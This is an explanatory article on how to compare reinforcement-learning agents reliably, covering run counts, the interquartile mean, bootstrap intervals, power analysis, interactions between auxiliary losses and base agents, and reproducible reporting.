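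According to Agarwal and colleagues, a tight estimate of the median on this benchmark requires 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers assume are enough. They also compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they artificially raised. Using medians, they needed about 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement reliably and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement. When they left the scores unchanged, the two medians could still differ by 20% with 100 runs each.

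The median is also biased when there are few runs. Suppose an agent always scores 0.18 on one game and 0.50 on another, and scores 0 or 0.40 with equal probability on a third. Its true averages are 0.18, 0.50 and 0.20, so the true median is 0.20. With one run per game, the median is 0.18 half the time and 0.40 the other half, which averages to 0.29. If the two steady scores were 0.02 and 0.22 instead, the true median would still be 0.20, but the one-run median would average 0.12.

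The size and direction of this bias depend on the agent, so it doesn't cancel out in a comparison. SPR's expected median was 0.03 higher with five runs than with 100, a difference of more than a third of its average lead of 0.08 over DrQ(ε). Comparing one agent's score from five runs with another's from 20 may therefore favour one of them even if neither had unusually good runs.

Results on the longer Atari benchmark are uncertain too. The original Rainbow scores came from one run per game. Agarwal and colleagues calculated confidence intervals from five runs on each of 55 games. The interval for C51 overlapped substantially with the interval for a DQN that used the Adam optimiser, although researchers generally consider C51 much better than DQN.

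### Three tools for a handful of runs

Since few teams can afford 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend measures that work better with fewer. An invented experiment with two games and four runs per game shows how they work:

| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.90, 1.00, 1.10 |
| With the method | 0.00, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.80, 1.00, 1.10, 1.20 |

**The interquartile mean (IQM)** averages the middle half of an arm's scores, so with eight scores it drops two at each end:

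- Control: (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.80 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.65
- With the method: (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 1.00) / 4 = 0.725

The gain is 0.075, compared with 0.05 for the ordinary mean. On Atari 100k, the interquartile mean (IQM) has much narrower confidence intervals and much less bias than the median. For SPR, increasing the number of runs from three to 100 changed the expected IQM by 0.006 and the expected median by 0.05.

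The IQM can hide failed runs. In the example, one run with the method scored 0 on game A, but a score of 0.40 would have given the same IQM. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) found rare but disastrous DQN runs in nearly every simple task they tried, including agents that learned to jump off a cliff. They consider the IQM most useful across many games. Within a single game, it can discard the runs that reveal a weakness.

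Hundal and colleagues compared implementations using the stratified bootstrap, a resampling method. In this example, it redraws four scores for each game and arm, with replacement. One draw for the method could be 0.00, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.60 on game A and 0.80, 1.00, 1.20 and 1.20 on game B, which gives an IQM of 0.70. If the control's draw gives 0.65, the gain is 0.05. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the gains form the interval.

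"Stratified" means the draws stay within each game, so every game keeps its weight. In the example, the gain in the ordinary mean has a bootstrap standard error of about 0.08. Its 95% interval is roughly −0.10 to 0.20, so these runs can't show whether the method helps.

The bootstrap resamples only the scores already collected, so it can miss rare failures. Patterson and colleagues describe a task in which about 5% of DQN runs fail badly. A sample of ten runs will include no failures about 60% of the time, and the interval will then be too high and too narrow. The usual bootstrap also treats the games as fixed, so it doesn't show how the gain might change on other games. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well, the intervals became much wider.

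Researchers disagree about how many runs the bootstrap needs. In tests with DER, Agarwal and colleagues found that 95% intervals for the IQM and median were reliable with about ten runs per game, but too narrow with three. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) advise against relying on bootstrap intervals from fewer than 100 runs. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small tasks to get nearly exact averages, then checked how often intervals from smaller samples missed those averages.

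The two studies set different standards. Jordan and colleagues used the mean, which includes every failed run, and required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct simultaneously. Ten runs are therefore easier to defend for one IQM over 26 games than for ranking many agents by their means on a few tasks.

Here, the **probability of improvement**, which Hundal and colleagues also used, is the chance that a run with the method beats a control run on the same game. On game A, the method gets 10 points from 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of runs, or 0.625. On game B, it gets 10.5 out of 16, or 0.656. The average is 0.64.

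This measure ignores the size of each win. If the best run on game B had scored 12 instead of 1.2, the probability would still be 0.64, although the ordinary mean would rise from 0.70 to 2.05. The measure is useful for checking claims that one method beats another. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, Agarwal and colleagues found that this probability was only 50–70% for a number of published improvements.

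A single average can also hide the fact that agents rank differently on easy and hard games. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score. On Atari 200M, IQN seems to have more runs than Rainbow above twice the human score, but fewer above many lower thresholds. So the apparent benefit of an auxiliary method that mainly helps on hard games could depend on both the base agent and the summary score.

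### The precision of gains and interactions

Comparing an auxiliary method on C51 and Rainbow requires more runs than testing it on either agent. Suppose a benchmark score based on one run per game has a standard deviation of s in every arm, and each arm has n independent runs per game. The average score of one arm then has a variance of s²/n. When independent averages are added or subtracted, their variances add up:

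- A gain uses two averages, so its variance is 2s²/n and its standard error is s√(2/n).
- An interaction uses four averages, so its variance is 4s²/n and its standard error is 2s/√n.

With s = 0.10 and n = 5, the standard error is 0.063 for a gain and 0.089 for an interaction. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, and slightly more when there are few runs.

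In the invented case, the gains were 0.30 on C51 and 0.05 on Rainbow, so the interaction was −0.25. With these standard errors, its interval would run from about −0.43 to −0.07, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. If s were 0.20, the interval would run from about −0.60 to 0.10, which includes zero. Whether the four averages are convincing therefore depends on s, which many papers don't report.

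To measure an interaction as precisely as a gain, a team needs twice as many runs per arm, because 2s/√(2n) equals s√(2/n). Measuring an interaction also takes four arms instead of two, so the team needs four times as many runs in total. If five runs per arm are enough for the gain, the team needs 10 runs of each game to measure it and 40 to measure the interaction. Across 26 games, those totals are 260 and 1,040 training runs.

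In practice the difference is often larger, because an interaction may be smaller than the gain. If the interaction is half the size of the gain, a team needs 16 times as many runs in total to detect it as to detect the gain with the same reliability.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, introduced reinforcement-learning researchers to power analysis, which calculates the number of runs needed to detect an effect of a given size. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the usual formula for a gain of size Δ is

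runs per arm ≈ 15.7 · (s/Δ)²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies this kind of calculation to scores with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per arm, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. Detecting an interaction takes twice as many runs per arm as detecting a gain of the same size. With s = 0.10 on Atari, confirming the Rainbow group's gain of 0.05 would take about 63 runs per arm.

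### Significant on one agent and not on the other

A significant gain on Rainbow but not on C51 doesn't show that a method suits Rainbow better. Suppose the gain is 0.15 on Rainbow and 0.10 on C51, each with a standard error of 0.063. The Rainbow gain is 2.4 standard errors above zero, which is significant at the usual 5% level, and the C51 gain is 1.6 above zero, which is not. But the difference between the gains is only 0.05, with a standard error of 0.089. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.23, so the method could easily help C51 more.

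Gelman (2005) described this mistake in political science and psychology. It also occurs when results aren't close to the significance threshold. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) describes two identical experiments with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Most researchers would call the first result very strong and ignore the second. The results are 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero, a difference of 1.53, but the standard error of that difference is √2 times the standard error of either result. The two experiments therefore differ by only 1.1 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

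A result that isn't statistically significant is weak evidence that a method has no effect. With 5 to 15 runs, Agarwal and colleagues could not establish that SPR was better than DER, but with more runs the improvement was clear. They recommend avoiding significance tests because the tests reduce a result to yes or no and readers often misinterpret them.

A p-value of 0.05 means that results at least as extreme as those observed would occur 5% of the time if there were no true difference. Patterson and colleagues note that many people misread it as a 5% chance that the finding is wrong. Under reasonable assumptions, that chance may be as high as 26%.

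Both groups prefer intervals, which show the size of an effect as well as its uncertainty. Switching to intervals won't help readers who only check whether the interval includes zero, since that is equivalent to a significance test. Separate intervals for C51 and Rainbow can overlap even when the difference between the agents is clear, so a paper that claims an interaction needs an interval for the interaction itself.

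### Auxiliary heads and random-number generators

Researchers sometimes run both arms of a comparison with the same seeds and analyse the differences between matching runs. If seed 7 produces an easy start for both arms, that luck cancels out. But Patterson and colleagues point out that adding an auxiliary loss can break the match without anyone noticing.

Suppose a program uses one random number generator to draw the network's initial weights and then the agent's starting position. The version with the auxiliary method has an extra output layer, or head, that predicts the next state, so it draws more weights. Its starting position therefore comes from a later point in the random sequence, and the two agents start in different places and collect different experience even though they have the same seed.

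The solution is to give the agent and the environment separate random number generators. The auxiliary head then draws only from the agent's sequence, and both arms get the same starting positions. Nagarajan and colleagues also controlled initial weights, exploration, replay batches and sticky actions separately. Initial weights caused the largest relative spread in their experiment, so it may also help to give the auxiliary head its own generator and start the rest of the network from the same weights in both arms.

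How much separate generators help depends on the correlation ρ between matching runs. The standard error of the gain becomes s√(2(1 − ρ)/n). With s = 0.10 and n = 5, a correlation of 0.5 lowers it from 0.063 to 0.045, but a correlation of 0.1 lowers it only to 0.060. On Atari the benefit is probably close to the smaller reduction, since even identical DER agents with identical seeds gave weakly correlated scores. Separate generators should help more in short, simple tasks where the starting position strongly affects the result. They add almost no overhead, but they can't replace additional runs.

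*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) compares agents on the same 50 seeds and reports the average difference between runs with the same seed. It uses a separate random stream for the initial weights of its neural networks.

### How many runs papers use now

Fifty runs is still unusual. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), a review of work on controlling physical systems, describes 5 to 20 runs as standard. Among other papers from 2026, *Fuz-RL* uses ten seeds and *RL-IF* at least three. These examples suggest, but don't establish, that the typical number has risen only modestly from the three or five that were common on Atari 100k before 2021. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases.

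In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the average 95% interval across its eight tasks shrank from about ±90% of the mean with two seeds to ±40% with three and ±22% with five. But on two of the tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 varied more. A narrow interval from three runs may therefore be due to chance.

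Papers also use error bars to mean different things. *RL-IF* reports standard errors, while *Fuz-RL* reports standard deviations. For five runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error is 0.045 and the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 0.12 either way. The same data can therefore have error bars of three different lengths, so readers need to know which kind each paper uses when comparing results.

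In reinforcement learning for language models, a single training run can be too expensive to repeat. *Focal Reward* (2026) averages its main results over several evaluations but does not repeat all of its training runs with different seeds. If a model was trained only once, error bars from repeated evaluations show how precisely the model's performance was measured, but not whether a second training run would give the same gain.

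## Designing and reporting comparisons that can be reproduced

When two papers report different gains for the same auxiliary method, another team can usually work out why, but it takes several experiments that remove the differences between the papers in stages.

### Reconciling two papers

In the invented case, one group measured a gain of 0.30 on C51 and the other a gain of 0.05 on Rainbow. Suppose the C51 group trained on randomly shifted images when it used the method, but not in its control, and reported each run's best checkpoint. It tried several weights for the loss and chose λ = 1. The Rainbow group wrote its own code, used no shifts, scored its agents at the end of training and copied λ = 1 from the C51 paper. A third team could take six steps:

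1. Reproduce each base agent without the method.
2. Move both agents and the auxiliary loss into one codebase.
3. Run C51 and Rainbow, each with and without the loss, under one evaluation protocol.
4. Tune all four arms by the same rule.
5. Switch the remaining differences between the papers one at a time.
6. Run the chosen settings again with new seeds.

The base agents come first because a fault in either would affect every later result. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, a study of how to package experiments so that others can rerun them, describe a reproduced score as

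Y = μ + D + ε

Y is the score the team gets, and μ is the average score when people carry out the experiment as specified. D is the shift caused by anything the team did differently, and ε is random variation. Extra runs average out ε but leave D unchanged, so a team with a faulty C51 implementation can't correct its result by training more agents.

Wang and colleagues check whether a published score falls within a range around the new results. If the published score and the new one are both averages of five runs, a range of this kind is

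new average ± 2.78 · s · √(1/5 + 1/5)

where s is the standard deviation of the new runs. If the team's C51 averages 1.52 with s = 0.10, the range is 1.34 to 1.70, and the published 1.50 fits. A published score of 1.35 would have fitted too, so this check catches only large faults, and the team still has to run its own control. Wang and colleagues also require people to fix the seeds and the number of repeats before they see any scores. They forbid repeating valid runs until the result approaches the published one.

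After moving the loss to the new codebase, the team can run the old and new code on the same batch and network weights and compare the outputs, a small case of differential testing. The team then runs the C51 paper's full set-up. If the gain is again about 0.30, the code is probably not the cause. A much smaller gain would suggest that the original code does something the paper doesn't describe.

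For the four-arm comparison, the team uses no shifts and scores every agent at the end of training. C51's gain drops from 0.30 to 0.20, and Rainbow's stays at 0.05. If C51's gain had also stayed the same, a real interaction would have become much more likely. Two gains near 0.30 would have pointed to a problem in the Rainbow paper. If both had been near 0.05, it would have meant that something other than the loss produced most of the C51 result.

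The team then gives every arm the same number of tuning trials. Rainbow does better with λ = 0.1, which raises its gain to 0.13, while C51's gain slips to 0.18 because its control improves a little. The difference between the two gains is now only 0.05. Most of the interaction has disappeared, so the copied weight was probably responsible for much of the original gap. If the interaction had stayed the same size, it would have meant that the method helps Rainbow less than C51 even at a suitable weight.

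### Why the order of the switches matters

C51's gain fell from 0.30 to 0.20 when the team removed the shifts and changed the scoring rule at the same time. To separate the two, it can measure the gain under all four combinations:

| Gain on C51 | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts with the method only | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| No shifts | 0.22 | 0.20 |

If the team changes the scoring rule first, it will credit 0.06 to scoring and 0.04 to the shifts. If it removes the shifts first, it will credit 0.08 to the shifts and 0.02 to scoring. Both pairs add up to 0.10, and neither order is more correct. The effects of the two changes overlap, perhaps because the shifts make scores fluctuate more during training, so the best checkpoint's score owes more to luck. The team could report the average over both orders, 0.04 for scoring and 0.06 for the shifts, but the full table is more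 informative.

The same problem affects tests of an agent's components, such as those of Obando-Ceron and Castro. Adding a component to DQN measures its effect without the other components, while removing it from the full Rainbow measures its effect with all of them present. Reporting only one of these tests means choosing, perhaps unintentionally, whether the component is added first or last.

With six differences between two papers, changing them one at a time in a single order requires seven set-ups, including the start and the end. Running an order and its reverse requires 12, and testing all combinations requires 64. Each set-up needs an arm with the method and a control. Running one order and its reverse is a reasonable compromise, since a large disagreement between them indicates that the credit given to each difference depends on the order.

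### The final measurement

Patterson and colleagues recommend a two-stage workflow. Researchers first choose settings using several runs of each, and widen the search if the best value is at the edge of its range. They then run the chosen settings in a separate experiment. Suppose the team does this with 20 new runs per game in every arm:

| Stage | Gain on C51 | Gain on Rainbow | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
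| Published | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| One codebase and protocol | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| All arms tuned | 0.18 | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| New runs | 0.16 | 0.11 | −0.05 |

If benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs, the 95% intervals are about 0.10 to 0.22 for C51's gain and 0.05 to 0.17 for Rainbow's, so the method helps both agents. The interval for the interaction is about −0.14 to 0.04, so chance could explain what remains of the gap. A team would need about 126 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.05, and few teams would consider that worthwhile.

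### What to report

The third team could have skipped much of this work if both papers had reported eight things:

| Item | Example | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Components of every arm | Rainbow with three of its six additions; no image shifts in either arm | Crediting the loss with a bundled change, or assuming the full Rainbow |
| Code version | Library release and commit; ALE version | Rebuilding a different agent from a link that has since changed |
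| Loss weight | λ = 1 on C51, 0.1 on Rainbow | Mistaking an unsuitable weight for an interaction |
| Settings tried | Eight per arm, with their ranges and the rule for choosing | Comparing the best of eight settings with an untuned control |
| Game options | 25% sticky actions, all 18 actions, 30-minute limit, lost lives don't end episodes | Borrowing a control score from a different version of the games |
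| Scoring rule | Average of 100 episodes after training | Comparing best checkpoints with final scores, as happened with CURL and DER |
| Runs per arm | 20 per game, chosen in advance, none dropped | Mistaking luck for a difference between agents |
| Raw scores | One row for each run, game and evaluation | Leaving readers unable to recalculate gains with another average or scale |

With four arms, 26 games, 20 runs and one evaluation per run, the raw scores fill only 2,080 rows. Readers can use them to calculate the interaction even if the authors never considered it. The scores don't show how many settings the authors tried and discarded, so the table needs entries for both the raw scores and the number of settings tried.

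### Released runs and shared code

Researchers can release much more than a table of scores. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of nearly 25,000 training runs from 12 libraries. Each run comes with its hyperparameters, exact software versions, and the command that started it, including the seed. Another team can rerun a control arm from this information or reuse the existing scores.

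Huang and colleagues tested one change to PPO, which normally trains its value estimates on targets that mix real rewards with its own later estimates. Their version used only real rewards in the targets. They took existing runs from Stable Baselines3 as the control, retrieved the code and commands, made the change, and trained the new version three times on each of 15 tasks. The change lowered scores on Atari games and made little difference on the other tasks. This design isolates the change well, although three runs per task can reveal only large effects.

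Cleanba's developers wanted to compare their library, which trains agents on several machines at once, with earlier implementations of an agent called IMPALA. They found only smoothed learning curves for a set of games that didn't match the usual 57, so they had to train the older agents again. According to Huang and colleagues, many libraries still publish only plots or summaries. Dopamine, one of the best exceptions, provides raw scores for each seed and trained agents to download. A team that adds a loss to Dopamine's C51 or Rainbow may therefore already have a control, provided it uses the same version and settings.

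If a control's average is 0.045 too low by chance, every paper that reuses that control will overstate its gain by 0.045. Ten such papers would look like ten independent successes, even though the same chance error inflated all ten results.

Shared code can spread errors, as the inconsistency in RLlib's SAC could have done. But using separate code for each arm of a comparison is worse, because a difference between libraries can then be mistaken for an improvement, as could have happened with PPO on Double Dunk. When both arms use the same codebase, an error that lowers their scores equally doesn't affect the difference between them.

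Errors that affect the arms of a comparison unequally don't cancel, so a team with an important result should repeat the comparison in a second, independently written codebase. The team must rerun every arm there, because differences between arms from separate codebases could come from the code rather than the methods.

The Open RL Benchmark examples show that reusing runs is practical, but nobody has shown that papers reusing them reach more reliable conclusions. Huang and colleagues also warn that libraries evaluate agents differently and use different names for similar measurements, and that the collection doesn't track versions of its runs.

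### Checklists and checks by reviewers

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist for authors in 2019, and three other leading AI conferences followed. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 56,800 conference papers for seven kinds of documentation, such as open code and software versions. Among empirical papers, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024.

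The checklists probably explain little of the improvement. Coakley and colleagues compared trends before and after the new rules for all seven items at five conferences. Only 15 of the 35 trends became steeper, which is no more than chance would produce. Hardware descriptions were the exception. At NeurIPS, the share of papers that included them grew by less than one percentage point a year before the rules and by nearly 12 afterwards. The test may slightly understate the checklists' effect, because growth has to slow as an item approaches 100%, and 91% of papers already used open datasets by 2024.

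Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They applied success rates from an earlier study rather than rerunning any experiments. Researchers in that study reproduced six of seven papers with code and data and five of 15 with data only, so the estimate is very rough.

Checklists like these also miss many of the problems with auxiliary methods. A paper could document all seven items and still have an unfair control, because none of them is specifically about how much the control was tuned or whether it shared the method's other changes.

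Code sharing may be falling. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, found that it dropped markedly in 2025 at all five conferences they studied. They propose that authors submit training logs, result files and the code that calculates the reported numbers, so that reviewers can check them without training anything. In a small trial with five reviewers, checking took about five minutes with a short script and 45 minutes to an hour with a longer one.

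On Atari, a reviewer would recalculate averages and gains from the raw scores. A reviewer who did this would have caught the miscounted wins in the paper by van Hasselt and colleagues, but would have missed the problem with CURL if the file contained only the best of each run's ten evaluations, so the file needs a row for every evaluation. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could also forge the files.

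### AI agents that reproduce papers

AI agents can now do some of the work of reproduction. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four agents 100 machine-learning papers from NeurIPS 2025 and asked them to reproduce one chosen result from each:

| What the authors had released | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent had to train the model | 27% |
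| No code, so the agent had to write it | 15% |

None of the four agents used a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the best current agents would probably do better. Retraining an Atari agent from released code resembles the middle row, and implementing a loss from a paper without released code resembles the last row. The agents' most common mistake, in 63 of 400 attempts, was to write the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. Reproducing the base agent first is one such check.

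Wang and colleagues tested models from Anthropic and Google and got much higher reproduction rates. The agents reproduced 76.4% of results using the original code, and 92.6% when another agent had first repaired the code, recorded the software environment, added scripts to launch each experiment and written a guide. These tasks were easier than those in *RECLAIM* because Wang and colleagues kept only results that human reproducers had already confirmed. For 12.5% of the 1,463 results they first considered, the code ran properly but gave numbers that didn't match the published ones.

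Neither study tests whether agents can measure a method's gain over a baseline, because *ReproBridge* leaves out baselines and *RECLAIM* requires only one result per paper. An agent that reproduced CURL's published median would count as successful even though the comparison with DER was unfair. Agents could still greatly reduce the programming needed to move a loss function between codebases, but they don't reduce the number of training runs needed.

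### Smaller test suites

Training is the main expense. With 20 runs per task in each of four arms, the final comparison would take roughly this long:

| Test suite | Training runs | Hours per run | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 200M, 57 games | 4,560 | 120 | 547,000 |
| Atari-5, 200 million frames | 400 | 120 | 48,000 |
| Atari 100k, 26 games | 2,080 | 3.4 on average | 7,000 |
| MinAtar, 5 games | 400 | 13 | 5,200 |
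| Classic control, 4 tasks | 320 | Under 2, without a GPU | Under 640 |

The times per run come from Obando-Ceron and Castro and, for Atari 100k, from the SPR experiments. Newer hardware would reduce them.

In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) chose a set of five games, also called Atari-5, to stand in for the full 57-game Atari benchmark. They collected published scores for 62 algorithms and, for sets of five games, fitted a formula that predicts an algorithm's median score on the full benchmark from its scores on those five. The best set was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert, with a typical error of about 10%.

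An error of 10% on a score of 1.50 is 0.15, which is three times the Rainbow group's gain. Some of that error would cancel in a comparison between two similar arms, but a test on a later paper shows that this isn't guaranteed:

| Agent | Median over the full benchmark | Atari-5 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| C51 | 109% | 96% |
| IQN | 129% | 95% |
| C2D (the paper's new agent) | 133% | 111% |
| Rainbow | 147% | 118% |

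Aitchison and colleagues conclude that using Atari-5 would not have materially changed the paper's results, since C2D still ranks above C51 and IQN and below Rainbow. That conclusion is fair for ranking whole agents, but IQN's lead of 20 percentage points over C51 disappeared on Atari-5, and a difference of that size may be the entire finding for an auxiliary method. They also warn that Atari-5 poorly predicts performance on games with hard exploration, and they provide three separate games for tuning.

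Results on MinAtar, the set of miniature Atari games that Obando-Ceron and Castro used, differed from those on full Atari mainly for distributional prediction. This is the only addition that C51 and Rainbow share, so MinAtar is an especially doubtful substitute in this case. Small tasks are more useful for finding likely causes. Obando-Ceron and Castro first ran ten agents per method on the control tasks and got inconclusive results, but the tasks took little enough compute that they could increase this to 100. A team could use such tasks to see which of several switches matters most, then test only that one on Atari.

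A team can limit the compute it needs by not testing every combination of differences. It only has to run all four combinations for the comparison of two base agents with and without the loss. For the other differences, the team can switch half of them together, see whether the gain changes, and then divide the responsible half again. If one of six differences is responsible, this takes at most three rounds. The method can fail when two differences have opposite effects, because switching them together may leave the gain unchanged.

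### What benchmarks are for

How much of this work is worthwhile depends on what the benchmark is for. Most researchers use benchmarks to rank methods. In a survey of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement-learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, Jordan and colleagues found that 91% compared performance and only 35% included experiments on how an algorithm works. Rankings help people choose the best-performing agent for a particular job, and a common test can show that an appealing idea doesn't help.

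Jordan and colleagues object that reliable rankings take too much computation and don't explain why a method works. In their tests with eight algorithms, finding the best one could take hundreds or thousands of runs per task. Using more tasks often made this easier, as did comparing fewer algorithms, unless the best ones performed similarly. Comparing one method with its control is therefore less difficult than ranking many methods, but auxiliary methods often produce small differences, which are the hardest to confirm.

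They recommend more experiments that test how algorithms work. One example tested whether exploration methods improve an agent's behaviour everywhere or only in the places it often visits. They ran each method 100 times in a small maze with two goals, where they could calculate the best possible values exactly. Methods that restarted the agent in rarely visited places improved its behaviour over more of the maze. None of the methods came close to the best values across the whole maze, which could not have been seen from the usual score, measured from the starting position.

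Castro argues that researchers should use Atari games to learn how and why agents behave as they do, so that methods transfer to new problems. Better video-game players are not the ultimate goal. He considers the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) well suited to this, even though top scores are now hard to improve, because researchers know its games well, the games are varied, and professional designers made them for people, without favouring any learning algorithm. He recommends checking which games a method does better on, whether those games have something in common, and whether the pattern holds when the hyperparameters change.

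Castro also warns that chasing scores leads researchers to overfit to their benchmarks. This is a serious objection to a single standard protocol for the whole field, because researchers would gradually fit their methods to its games, training length and scoring rule. It is a much weaker objection to using one protocol within a comparison, where all the arms need the same conditions. Researchers can reduce the risk by tuning on separate games and repeating the final comparison under a second protocol, such as one with a longer training period.

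The two views are partly compatible. Jordan and colleagues would keep benchmarks as a check that an idea works outside a controlled experiment, and the MinAtar results show why that check matters. Patterson and colleagues accept both demonstrations of what a system can do and studies that test a hypothesis, and object mainly to confusing the two. For auxiliary methods, though, explanations seem more valuable than rankings, because a gain depends on both the method and the base agent and may not carry over to a different agent.

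In the invented case, the team might suspect that Rainbow's multi-step returns already provide some of the benefit of the auxiliary loss. It could add multi-step returns to C51, remove them from Rainbow, and measure how much the auxiliary loss improves each modified agent. If the team is right, the gain should shrink on C51 and grow on Rainbow, and other researchers would have reason to expect a smaller gain on any agent that uses multi-step returns. If neither gain changes, the explanation is probably wrong, even if the auxiliary loss does help C51 more than Rainbow.
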